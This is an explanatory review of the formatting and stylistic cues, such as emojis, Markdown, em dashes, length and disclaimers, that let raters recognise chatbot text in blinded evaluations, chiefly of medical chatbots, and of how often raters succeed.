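# Formatting Cues That Reveal Chatbot Text in Blinded Human Evaluation

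## What does a blinded comparison hide, and what does it leave visible?

In a blinded comparison, researchers ask people to score texts without telling them who or what wrote each one. Researchers use this method to compare a chatbot with a human expert or with another chatbot. They remove the names and shuffle the order, but they usually leave the texts much as they were written, so raters still see each text's length, line breaks, bold words and any emoji at the end. Some of these features are tells, surface features from which a rater can infer who or what wrote the text.

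Researchers hide which texts came from a chatbot because people already have opinions about chatbots. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for finding bias in studies of medical chatbots, that such opinions can shift a rating without the rater noticing. Medical researchers have worried about this kind of bias for decades. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled evidence from clinical trials, the most reliable of which came from 83 trials that allowed a comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. Unblinded assessors rated the treatments more favorably, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86, where 1 would mean that blinding made no difference. The effect was modest, and comparisons between separate trials gave less certain results. But judging whether a paragraph is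 empathetic leaves more room for opinion than judging whether a wound has healed, so there is little reason to expect text ratings to be less vulnerable to this bias.

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 early studies found in an October 2023 search. Only 16 of them (11.7%) described any blinding.

### The two usual designs

In one design the rater gives each answer a mark on a scale, most often a Likert scale, which is a short ladder of labelled steps running from, say, "very poor" to "very good". *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies (56%) used Likert scales. It also relays some old complaints about rating answers one at a time. Raters find the scales unintuitive and agree poorly with one another, and most of the usual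 statistics do not suit ordered steps. (An average treats the step from "poor" to "acceptable" as equal to the step from "good" to "very good", and nobody has promised that it is.)

In the other design, the rater sees two answers to the same question side by side and picks the better one. Public "arenas" work this way. On Compar:IA, which the French government runs, a user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user sees their names only after voting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner from the site. Votes like these produce the league tables that rank models.

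Formatting probably matters more when raters see answers side by side than when they see them one at a time. A few bold headings may go unnoticed in a single answer but stand out beside a plain paragraph. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that side-by-side choice amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. Its judges were language models, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same holds for human raters. Some researchers avoid the contrast on purpose. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, which compared doctors and language models on questions about rare diseases, raters rated answers only on scales, and the survey software kept them from directly comparing answers to the same question. A rater who works through a long batch could still notice that the answers come in two or three distinct styles.

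### An early example: doctors against ChatGPT

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, used both designs at once. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers reply. Moderators check the volunteers' credentials, so each question came with a verified physician's answer. The exchanges were all from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. In late December the researchers put each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, running GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

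The raters were licensed health professionals and co-authors of the paper, with three assigned to each question. They saw the patient's question and both answers in random order, labelled "response 1" and "response 2". The researchers had first removed "revealing information", giving statements such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" as an example. They do not report changing the answers' length or layout.

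The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On the five-point scales, its answers averaged 4.13 for quality, against 3.26 for the physicians', and 3.65 for empathy, against 2.15.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, about four times the physicians' 52. One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician replied in three sentences that the patient would probably be fine, should flush the eye, and could call Poison Control. ChatGPT opened with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, said when to seek help, and closed by reassuring the patient that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, and they may well have been right, but they very likely had some idea which answer came from the chatbot.

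Ayers and colleagues examined the effect of length. When they kept only the physicians' answers above the median length, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. Even these answers were generally shorter than ChatGPT's, since the longest quarter began at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers ran to 168 words or more. The subgroups therefore don't show what raters would prefer at equal length. The falling preference also doesn't prove that raters were rewarding length, because physicians who wrote more may also have given better advice.

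Other researchers spotted the weakness on the day of publication. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, granted that the blinding was "probably formally true" but thought that "length and style surely made it obvious in practice". Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing at Edinburgh, objected that without a control for length nobody could tell whether the raters had judged style or content. Davenport's remark is a good conjecture, but Ayers and colleagues do not report checking whether their raters could tell the answers apart.

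Researchers can control for length before the rating begins. In *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked ChatGPT to answer in about as many words as the human had used. The wide margin on Reddit did not appear in every study. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* compared ChatGPT with doctors on questions about inflammatory bowel disease, and raters preferred the chatbot in 48.4% of 1,578 evaluations, which is not statistically different from 50%.

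### Hiding the label and hiding the source

Ayers and colleagues hid an answer's label by writing "response 1" at the top. This would hide the answer's source only if raters could not work it out from the text. Unblinding occurs when a rater works out the source even though nobody has revealed the label.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, the answers were unlabelled, but all three raters, who were also co-authors, could still reliably pick out ChatGPT's. The paper calls this "de facto unblinding". The same problem can arise when every answer comes from a chatbot. In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, five doctors and nurses scored six chatbots labelled Model 1 to Model 6. The researchers removed cues to each product where they could, but acknowledged that a rater might still recognise one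 by its language, its structure or the way it presented its sources. Ye and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether "naive blinding" worked, for instance by asking the raters which answers came from the AI.

Much of the layout that remains after a name is removed starts out as Markdown, the plain-text codes chatbots use to mark bold type, headings and lists. A pair of asterisks on either side of a word makes it bold, a hash sign at the start of a line makes the line a heading, and a hyphen makes it a list item. A chat window turns these codes into formatted text, but a survey form may not. If it doesn't, the rater sees the bare asterisks and hashes, which could reveal a chatbot more clearly than bold type would, since few people write to a patient that way. Length, line breaks and emojis are not Markdown, but they also reach the rater unless someone removes them.

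### Three routes from layout to score

Suppose a rater gives a chatbot's neatly laid-out answer a 5 but would have given the same words in a plain block of text a 4. The layout could have raised the score in at least three ways.

Headings and bullet points may lead a rater to recognise a chatbot's text even when its source is hidden. A rater who thinks well of chatbots then gives it a higher score, and one who distrusts them gives it a lower score. This is attribution bias, a change in the score of the same text caused by what the rater believes about its source.

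A rater may also simply like headings. Someone who finds bold type crisp or emojis childish will score a text accordingly, whoever wrote it. This format preference doesn't depend on the rater guessing the source.

Or the layout may have made the answer easier to use. A parent checking how much medicine to give can find the dose faster in a numbered list than in the middle of a long paragraph. *MDEval* (2025), a test of how well language models handle Markdown, is based on the view that Markdown formatting directly affects how readable and well structured an answer is in a web chatbot.

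Even perfect blinding only prevents raters from recognizing who wrote an answer. They can still enjoy the bold type or find the dose quickly because of the layout. Stripping the layout from every answer would prevent all three effects, but it would also remove any real help the layout gave.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each tell a patient how to take a course of tablets, and their answers contain the same five instructions. Raters give the chatbot's numbered list 4.2 out of 5 and the doctor's paragraph 3.7.

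If the researcher wanted to know which of the two has the sounder medical knowledge, that half point is an error, because the instructions are identical and the difference in score comes from layout. Layout is then a confound, a factor that differs between the things compared and affects the score, so its effect is mistaken for the one under study. But the half point is a finding if the researcher wanted to know which message would serve the patient better and the list does help the patient take the tablets correctly. In that case layout is a mediator, a factor through which the source affects the score.

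Strictly, the chatbot produced the list in both cases, so a causal diagram would place layout between source and score each time. The cases differ in whether the researcher wants to count that path, and the terminology varies accordingly. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which corrects a language-model judge's bias towards long answers, lists length among the "confounders" in one place and the "undesirable mediators" in another. "Undesirable" here reflects the researchers' decision not to count the path through length.

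Some confounds are easier to identify. Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023), in *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter about the Reddit study, pointed out that the physicians wrote in a social media style while ChatGPT wrote in its usual chat style. They argued that the results might have been more comparable if ChatGPT had been told to reply like a Reddit user. This difference in style came from the setting rather than from anything inherent to doctors or chatbots, so a study comparing their merits has no reason to count it.

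Researchers differ on whether to count formatting that makes an answer easier to use. In *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, two dentists scored 160 unedited chatbot answers about diet, partly on how easily a patient could understand the advice. Layout belongs in a score like that. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians vote between language models, and the analysis treats length, headings, lists and bold type as "spurious presentation variations" and tries to separate them from the information in the answer. That makes sense for comparing the models' medical knowledge, but "spurious" is a strong word for formatting that might help a clinician who is between appointments find a drug interaction.

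Length is hard to interpret because a longer answer may be padded or may be more complete. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares side-by-side preferences with scoring against a list of criteria. By one estimate, about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. But the answers designed to be better also tended to be longer, and the paper warns against reading the figure as bias. Zilinskas and colleagues face the same problem with the French votes. Users may be swayed by presentation regardless of content, or stronger models may produce clearer structure as part of a better answer, and the researchers conclude that the votes cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Separating the two would require an experiment that varies the presentation and holds the content fixed.

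## Which surface features give chatbot text away?

The best-known list of tells comes from Wikipedia, where volunteer editors clean up passages that people pasted in from chatbots. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes their guide, which draws on "many thousands of instances" of AI-generated text. The editors warn that the punctuation and formatting signs may not hold outside Wikipedia. This matters for blinded comparisons because a feature gives a text away only if one source uses it much more often than the other, and the other source might be a doctor typing on a forum or a second chatbot. Identifying a tell therefore requires measuring how often each source uses the feature, but researchers have often measured only the chatbot's rate.

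### Emojis

Models learn to use emojis from the messages and posts in their training data, and later training can encourage or suppress their use. The starkest figures come from *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, in which Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) compared 300 text messages, each written to trick a particular person into clicking a link. GPT-4 wrote half of them, and students wrote the other half from the same prompts, in a form that accepted emojis. Emojis appeared in 66% of GPT-4's messages and 2% of the students'.

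A reader who put every message with an emoji down to AI, and every other message down to a person, would have been right about 82% of the time. The 25 people the messages targeted were right 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Only five of them mentioned emojis when explaining their guesses. Two took an emoji as a sign of AI, and three took it as a sign of a person, because they weren't sure AI could produce one. So a feature can separate two piles of text quite well and still be useless to a rater with the wrong theory about it. (Someone who uses chatbots a lot would probably know better.)

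GPT-4's use of emojis also depended on the task. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, had three models write supportive replies to 120 Reddit posts about everyday troubles such as anxiety and problems at work. GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the model in the phishing study, and Mistral 7B used no emojis. Llama 2 used them often, and it used significantly more exclamation marks and question marks than the other two. Lee and colleagues also examined which words and symbols were associated with high empathy ratings. Emojis had most of the largest weights, though only the broken heart was statistically significant. Since only Llama 2 used emojis, we can't tell whether raters liked the emojis or the rest of its chatty style.

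A Washington Post analysis, reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, found that 70% of ChatGPT's messages in everyday use contained an emoji, with about a third containing the check mark. Few people put a check mark in front of their advice, so it is probably a stronger tell than a smiley.

### Bold type, headings, lists and line breaks

Chatbots pick up Markdown from the web. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) points to sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where people write in Markdown and which developers use heavily for training. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that human raters liked, and those raters tend to like visible structure. How much each stage contributes is unsettled. Freeburg counted 28 Markdown features in ten essays from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without the later training, and 5 from the finished chatbot. But *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*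 (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models at the earlier stage tend to write plain text.

In February and March 2026 Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics and counted the headings, bullet points, bold passages and numbered lists. The table gives rates per 1,000 words for seven of the models, along with their em dashes (the long dash).

| Writer | Markdown features | Em dashes | Em dashes when the prompt asked for plain prose |
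|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People (eight published essays) | no count | 3.23 | n/a |

The models ranged from about six Markdown features per 1,000 words to none. Step-by-step advice would probably contain more Markdown than essays, which are usually written in plain paragraphs. When Freeburg added a request for flowing prose without Markdown, only Claude Haiku 3.5 still used any, at about one feature per 1,000 words. One sentence in the prompt can therefore remove these cues.

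Stray Markdown symbols appear when someone copies chatbot text into a system that doesn't render Markdown. Wikipedia, for example, uses single quotation marks to code bold and italic type, so a chatbot's asterisks stay visible. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* lists them among the signs in the editors' guide, along with headings in title case. Some survey forms don't render Markdown either, so two studies of the same chatbot can find different cues if only one uses such a form.

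Line breaks are a less clear cue. Markdown marks a new paragraph with a blank line, so a chatbot's answer often has evenly spaced blocks, while a person typing into a box may send one solid paragraph. Raters may notice the even spacing. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, studied human and machine text in nine languages and found that the human texts varied a great deal in length, structure and style. A rater couldn't see that variation in a single answer but might notice it after reading twenty.

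### Dashes, quotation marks and parentheses

The em dash is the most famous tell. The usual explanation is that most keyboards have no key for it, as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out, so a person needs a shortcut or an autocorrect rule, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. That study found that em dashes became more common in medical preprints as language models spread. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found the same in US congressional press releases, and adds that models often leave no space on either side of the dash.

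Freeburg's counts suggest that em dashes are weaker evidence of chatbot text than their reputation implies. The eight human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was well inside the human range. However, published essayists are a poor stand-in for a doctor typing an answer on a phone, who probably uses hardly any. Short answers also have room for few em dashes. In 200 words, GPT-4.1 would average about two and GPT-4o less than one.

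Asking for plain prose removed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's em dashes but only 14% of GPT-4.1's. In a separate run, Freeburg banned em dashes outright, and GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words. Freeburg argues that the em dash is Markdown "leaking into prose". On this account, it marks a boundary, as a heading or a bullet does, but it is also ordinary punctuation, so an instruction to drop formatting doesn't cover it. The evidence for this is thin. The one comparison of a model before and after its later training rested on four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and Freeburg concedes that the theory is compatible with either a high rate or a low one. Other people have suggested that models learned to use em dashes from nineteenth-century books, or that human raters think dashes sound clever.

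Curly quotation marks also depend on where the text was typed. Word processors produce them automatically, while plain text boxes usually produce straight ones. *Wikipedia discussion* (2025), a summary of the editors' guide, lists curly marks among the signs of AI. If the doctors in a study draft their answers in a word processor and the chatbot's answers have straight marks, evaluators who rely on this sign will mistake the doctors' answers for the chatbot's.

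Parentheses are a more speculative cue. Chatbots tend to follow the edited-prose convention of giving a term in full and then its abbreviation, as in "deep vein thrombosis (DVT)". A doctor replying to a patient in fifty words is more likely to write "DVT" or just "a clot". The difference would disappear in a journal article, since journals ask authors to introduce abbreviations this way. Freeburg's counts don't include parentheses, so there is no rate to compare with those for dashes.

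### Length, disclaimers and citations

Critics of the Reddit study noticed length first, because ChatGPT's answers there were about four times as long as the physicians'. The gap was smaller in the phishing study, where GPT-4's messages averaged 338 characters and the students' averaged 238. Lee and colleagues suggest that models write at length because people tend to prefer longer answers and developers have trained on those preferences. When models in their study were asked for 100 to 150 words, Llama 2 averaged 219 and GPT-4 Turbo 186. Only Mistral's average, 137, was within the range. Researchers who tell a chatbot to match the length of a human answer therefore still have to check the word count.

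Some disclaimers directly identify the text as a chatbot's. The Wikipedia editors look for leftover refusals and for statements about a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Researchers usually remove these, as Ayers and colleagues did, but milder versions remain. In Lee and colleagues' study, "seek", "professional" and "health" were among the words that best distinguished GPT-4 Turbo's replies, which fits its tendency to send people to other sources of help. A researcher would probably not delete such advice as revealing, and a doctor might well give it too, but a rater who sees it in every second answer may start to suspect a chatbot.

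Citations can suggest either a human or a chatbot author. Wang and colleagues found that human texts contained links, references, and exact names and dates, while machine texts were generic. A chatbot that searches the web can reverse this pattern, because it may cite a source for every claim when a doctor cites none. Text copied from a chatbot can also contain leftover citation codes, which raters can recognize without analyzing the style. The Decoder reports that since February 2025 ChatGPT has been leaving codes made of the words "turn" and "search" with numbers attached.

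### What a simple classifier can learn from them

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, tested how well such features identify chatbot text when combined. They counted the features using regular expressions, search patterns that can find an em dash or a pair of asterisks, and fed the counts into a logistic regression, a basic statistical model that learns how much weight to give each one. Their list covered em dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type, headings, text length, wording such as "moreover" and "utilizing", and leftover fragments of prompts or templates.

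Vishnyakov and Gaintseva scored their simple classifier with AUROC, a standard measure for detectors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *AGENT-X*). They report it on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The classifier reached 76 to 82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of texts that models had generated, polished or rewritten, and 88 to 91 on DetectRL, which includes news, stories, reviews and scientific writing. On MIRAGE, then, it would score the AI text above the human one in about four of five random pairs. A rater comparing two answers side by side has a similar task, except that the rater's two answers at least address the same question.

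These figures overstate what formatting alone reveals. The classifier's most heavily weighted features included formal connectives and leaked templates as well as em dashes, and it had trained on the same kind of text that it later judged. The figures also understate how much a text reveals in total. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's main detector, which uses a language model's internal activity as it processes the text, scored 13 to 24 points higher than the classifier on MIRAGE and 9 to 12 points higher on DetectRL.

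The phishing messages gave a similar result. Francia and colleagues removed the emojis, punctuation and capital letters, made all the links look alike, cut the messages to matching lengths and trained a classifier on what remained. Its AUROC was still 0.954 on messages to recipients who were not in the training data, so the classifier could still use the wording after the formatting was removed. Some of that performance may reflect the particular students, who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, and Francia and colleagues don't present the classifier as a general detector.

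### Telling one chatbot from another

Many blinded comparisons contain only chatbot text, and the concern is that raters will recognise a particular chatbot. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural network on most of the answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the source correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

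When Sun and colleagues replaced every word with "xxx" and kept only the Markdown, a classifier still identified the chatbot with 73.1% accuracy. ChatGPT tended to put a heading on top and bold the key point of each numbered item, while Claude often used plain lists without bold or headings. When they kept the words but removed Markdown, punctuation and extra spacing, accuracy was 95.1%. Scrambling the word order only lowered it to 88.9%. Formatting alone is therefore enough to identify a chatbot fairly often, but a classifier can do very well without it if it has the words.

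Even a linear classifier that used only single words and word pairs named the right one of the five chatbots 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT's telltale words included "certainly" and "overall", and Claude's phrases included "according to" and "based on". Lee and colleagues built a similar classifier for their three models from common words, word pairs and emojis. Its F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model, were 0.96 for Llama 2, 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.86 for Mistral, where 1 is perfect. Llama 2's strongest giveaways were "hey", "oh" and "totally", and Mistral's was saying it was sorry to hear something. On this evidence, chatbots have something very like an idiolect, which is one person's distinctive way of using language. A linguist writing in Scientific American proposed checking whether ChatGPT has one.

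These results don't predict how well a human rater would do, because Sun and colleagues trained their network on 10,000 labelled answers from each chatbot, and a rater normally gets none. Models from the same family are also harder to tell apart. Accuracy across four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing, so blinding is probably better in a study that compares versions of one model than in one that compares models from rival companies. A rater may also recognise the general style of a chatbot but name the wrong one. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then showed the network Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

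### Why a fixed list goes out of date

A rate measured on one model doing one task is a poor guide to other models and tasks. GPT-4 put emojis in most of its phishing texts, while a closely related model put none in its supportive replies. Asking for plain prose eliminated headings from the essays in Freeburg's study. The interface matters too, because a chat website may give the model hidden style instructions that are absent when a researcher uses the developer interface. Freeburg's models ran without these instructions, so their rates may differ from what users of the same models saw on the companies' own sites.

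Developers also change their models on purpose, and they have a reason to train away a tell once enough people complain about it. GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4 produced 1.43. Freeburg notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged adjusting em dash use in response to what users wanted. A researcher named Reinhart found grammatical patterns in older versions of ChatGPT and says in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that some have shrunk or disappeared in newer ones. A rater who learned to spot chatbots from GPT-4.1's dashes could easily mistake GPT-5.4 for a person.

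Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* draws on 490,000 English-language samples from the web and finds that words and punctuation typical of AI have become more common since ChatGPT's release. Some of that is chatbot text that people have posted, and some may be people picking up the style from what they read. RTÉ notes that the two are hard to distinguish. Ayers and colleagues avoided this problem because their physicians had written their answers before ChatGPT came out, but a researcher who collects doctors' answers today can't assume that the doctors wrote all of the text themselves.

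## How often do raters recognise chatbot text?

Raters range from recognising chatbot text almost every time to doing no better than chance. Comparing them requires knowing how often they label human text as AI as well as how often they correctly identify chatbot text, because a rater who calls everything AI will catch every chatbot text but mislabel every human one. If raters call 45% of the chatbot texts and 45% of the human texts AI, they can't tell the two apart. When a rater sees one text of each kind and has to say which is which, accuracy alone is enough, and guessing gives 50%.

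### Raters who hardly ever missed

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's answers with those of a team of physicians and pharmacists at Hannover Medical School who answer hospital doctors' questions about drugs. Researchers entered each of 70 consecutive questions from 2023 into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in the original German. They deleted sentences in which ChatGPT identified itself, then showed raters the two answers together, labelled A and B in random order. The three raters were doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience. The least experienced recognised ChatGPT's answer 69 times out of 70, and the other two recognised it every time.

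All three raters also preferred the physicians' answers, in 97% to 100% of cases. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians', so a rater could probably have done well at identifying ChatGPT by picking the longer answer. The researchers didn't examine how the raters recognised ChatGPT's answers. They suggest that the raters had used chatbots and may have known from the Reddit study that chatbots write longer answers.

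Raters can also recognise chatbot text very well when it is close in length to the human text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. Annotators read one article at a time, without its title, and said whether a person or an AI had written it and why.

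Four annotators who rarely used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human articles as AI, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. Five other annotators, who regularly used chatbots for writing and editing, judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong once. Nobody had trained these five or told them which articles they had got wrong.

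The majority vote makes the five annotators look slightly better than they would in a blinded comparison, where raters don't usually pool their guesses about the source. Individually, they caught about 87% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones. One annotator missed all 30 articles in the hardest batch. For that batch, the researchers had turned the annotators' clues into a guide and told o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to avoid everything in it.

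Russell and colleagues selected five people to find the upper limit of human performance. One had stood out in a pilot. The other four came from a group of ten frequent chatbot users who first took a test of five articles. Five of the ten failed it, and one more scored below 90% on the full set of 60. The test articles were hard, so failing didn't make someone a bad detector. But only five of the eleven frequent users qualified, and the paper's title claims more than that by saying such people "are accurate and robust detectors".

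### Raters who did little better than guess

Mehta, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, asked ten subject experts at a medical school to grade essay answers. Each expert graded the answers to one question, usually five by students and two by Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. The experts didn't know that AI had written any of the answers until they had finished grading, when the researchers asked them to identify which ones it had written.

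The experts correctly identified the source of 36 of the 68 answers. They labelled 45% of the AI answers and 44% of the students' answers as AI, so they showed almost no ability to tell the two apart in this small study. Labelling every answer "student" would have been more accurate, with 48 of the 68 correct.

The individual results ran from none out of seven to seven out of seven. The expert who got all seven wrong must have separated the students' answers from the chatbot's perfectly and then labelled them the wrong way round. It could have been luck, but the phishing study also had raters who noticed a real difference and misread it. (This expert had used AI detection software, which evidently didn't help.)

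The other low result comes from *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (Huang, Berry and colleagues, 2025). People in a weight-loss trial read ten short messages about a week's eating, exercise and weight, five written by a human coach and five by GPT-3.5. As in the essay study, they rated the messages before being asked about AI.

In the first round, 47 participants recognised 70% of the AI messages. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to ask for a single paragraph in a "very encouraging and empathetic" tone with some humour. Another 40 participants mistook half of the new AI messages for the coach's.

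Participants could tell the chatbot's messages from the coach's to some extent, although Huang and colleagues describe the result as no better than chance. They called only about 28% of the coach's messages AI, a smaller share than for the chatbot's messages. The published percentages for the coach's messages add up to 90%, but even if the missing tenth were all wrong answers, the figure would be 38%. Participants' recognition of chatbot messages looked like guessing because they were reluctant to call anything AI.

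### Why the results differ so much

Many results fall between these extremes. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) tested 42 students, most of them in computer science, on 20 short survey answers. The students were right 76% of the time. In a study covering nine languages, Wang and colleagues tested 19 native speakers who all worked or studied in language processing. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% but ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the texts.

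| Study | Raters | How they saw the texts | Length, chatbot against human | Chatbot text called AI | Human text called AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | 3 doctors | In pairs | 186 against 77 words | 99–100% | n/a |
| Russell and colleagues, selected frequent users | 5 writers, editors and teachers | Singly | Similar | 87% | 6% |
| Russell and colleagues, other annotators | 4 people | Singly | Similar | 57% | 52% |
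| Lebrun and colleagues | 42 students | Singly | 71 against 58 words | 73% | 21% |
| Huang and colleagues, first prompt | 47 trial participants | Ten in a batch | Both short | 70% | 20% |
| Huang and colleagues, second prompt | 40 trial participants | Ten in a batch | Both short | 50% | 28% |
| Mehta and colleagues | 10 subject experts | Six or seven in a batch | Not reported | 45% | 44% |

Experience with chatbots probably matters most. Russell and colleagues provide the best evidence, because their two groups read the same 60 articles and got very different results. The kind of experience seems to matter too. One of the four weak annotators used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and didn't use them for writing. Among the five strong annotators, one who knew only ChatGPT caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but 80% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Three others who had never used Claude didn't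 have this difficulty with its articles.

**Subject expertise** alone helps raters much less. The essay graders were experts in their subjects but did no better than chance. In Hannover, a doctor with one year of experience did almost as well as a specialist with 23 years. Expertise should help when a chatbot makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. GPT-3.5 made many such mistakes in Hannover, whereas Bing Chat's essays scored about as well as the students'.

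Seeing two texts side by side should make chatbot text easier to recognise, because a rater only has to decide which one sounds more like a chatbot. Wang and colleagues found higher accuracy with pairs, but the paired and single texts were also of different kinds. Their Russian rater scored 100% on pairs of news stories and 80% on single academic summaries, which may be harder to judge. Raters who are already good don't seem to need this help. Three raters of Chinese student essays averaged 97% even when both essays in a pair, or neither, could have been written by AI.

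Matching the length of chatbot and human answers makes the chatbot's harder to recognise, but doesn't prevent recognition. In *Doctor AI?*, a pilot study by Moore, Magnante and colleagues (2024), three neuropsychologists and GPT-3.5 each answered five common questions about dementia and ageing, with GPT-3.5 matching the clinicians' average length. A fourth neuropsychologist tried to pick the chatbot's answer from each set of four and was right four times out of five. Someone guessing would do that well less than 2% of the time, but the study had only one rater. In the study by Nov, Singh and Mann, which also matched length, participants correctly identified about 65% of both the chatbot's answers and the human ones, according to Lebrun and colleagues.

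Recognition rates depend less on the model than one might expect. Raters in the Hannover study almost always recognised GPT-3.5's text, but raters took its text for human half the time when it acted as a weight-loss coach. Stronger models are not always harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues' Italian rater recognised 88% of the news stories by a small Italian model and all of GPT-4o's. Perhaps fine-tuning on Italian made the small model's text sound more natural, or perhaps GPT-4o's text was recognisable because it was so polished.

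The prompt can considerably affect how often raters recognise chatbot text. Wang and colleagues had their raters write new prompts that told the models to avoid bullet points and Markdown, include specific details, and vary length and tone. Average accuracy fell to 72.5%, but because the prompts changed all of these things together, it is unclear how much of the fall came from the formatting. In the essay study, the people who generated the AI answers also kept revising their prompts until the answers met the school's standards, which may have removed some of the chatbot's usual style.

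Recognition rates also depend on the kind of text. Wang and colleagues' raters were right about Vietnamese news 80% of the time, but about Vietnamese Wikipedia text only 51% of the time. The researchers attribute the lower score to models having seen so much of Wikipedia in training that they imitate it very well. A rater reading Arabic tweets scored 50%, which is less surprising because a tweet contains few clues.

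Researchers can't use the recognition rate from one study to tell whether raters in another could recognise the chatbot. Asking those raters directly, which is called a guess test, is much safer.

### The cues raters name and the cues that work

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons in their strong annotators' explanations. Formatting came up in 15.0% of the explanations, compared with 53.1% for vocabulary, 35.9% for sentence structure, and 24.8% for grammar and punctuation. The formatting clues included headings with every word capitalised, lists with a bold phrase at the start of each item, and paragraphs of similar length.

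That 15% is probably too low for the usual comparison between a chatbot and a doctor. The human texts here were edited magazine and newspaper articles, which often have headings, so their layout differed less from a chatbot's than a medical forum post's would. Wang and colleagues' raters, however, listed bullet points and Markdown symbols among the main signs of machine text. That study's human texts were mostly solid blocks, and the researchers suspect that this was partly because collecting or converting the texts had removed their layout. If so, the raters noticed a real difference between the two sets of texts, but it had little to do with how people write.

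The cues raters say they relied on may also differ from the features that distinguish chatbot text from human text. Lebrun and colleagues' questionnaire study shows this. They took ten answers that people had written in an earlier survey, had ChatGPT answer the same questions, and reworded its answers with Undetectable.AI, a tool for getting chatbot text past detection software. Afterwards, they asked the students who had judged the answers how they had decided.

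Of the 42 students, 22 mentioned grammar or spelling, and they generally took mistakes as a sign of a human writer. But the human answers contained 10 mistakes and the AI answers 13. Looking for mistakes would have worked on ChatGPT's original answers, which had none, but the rewording tool added some.

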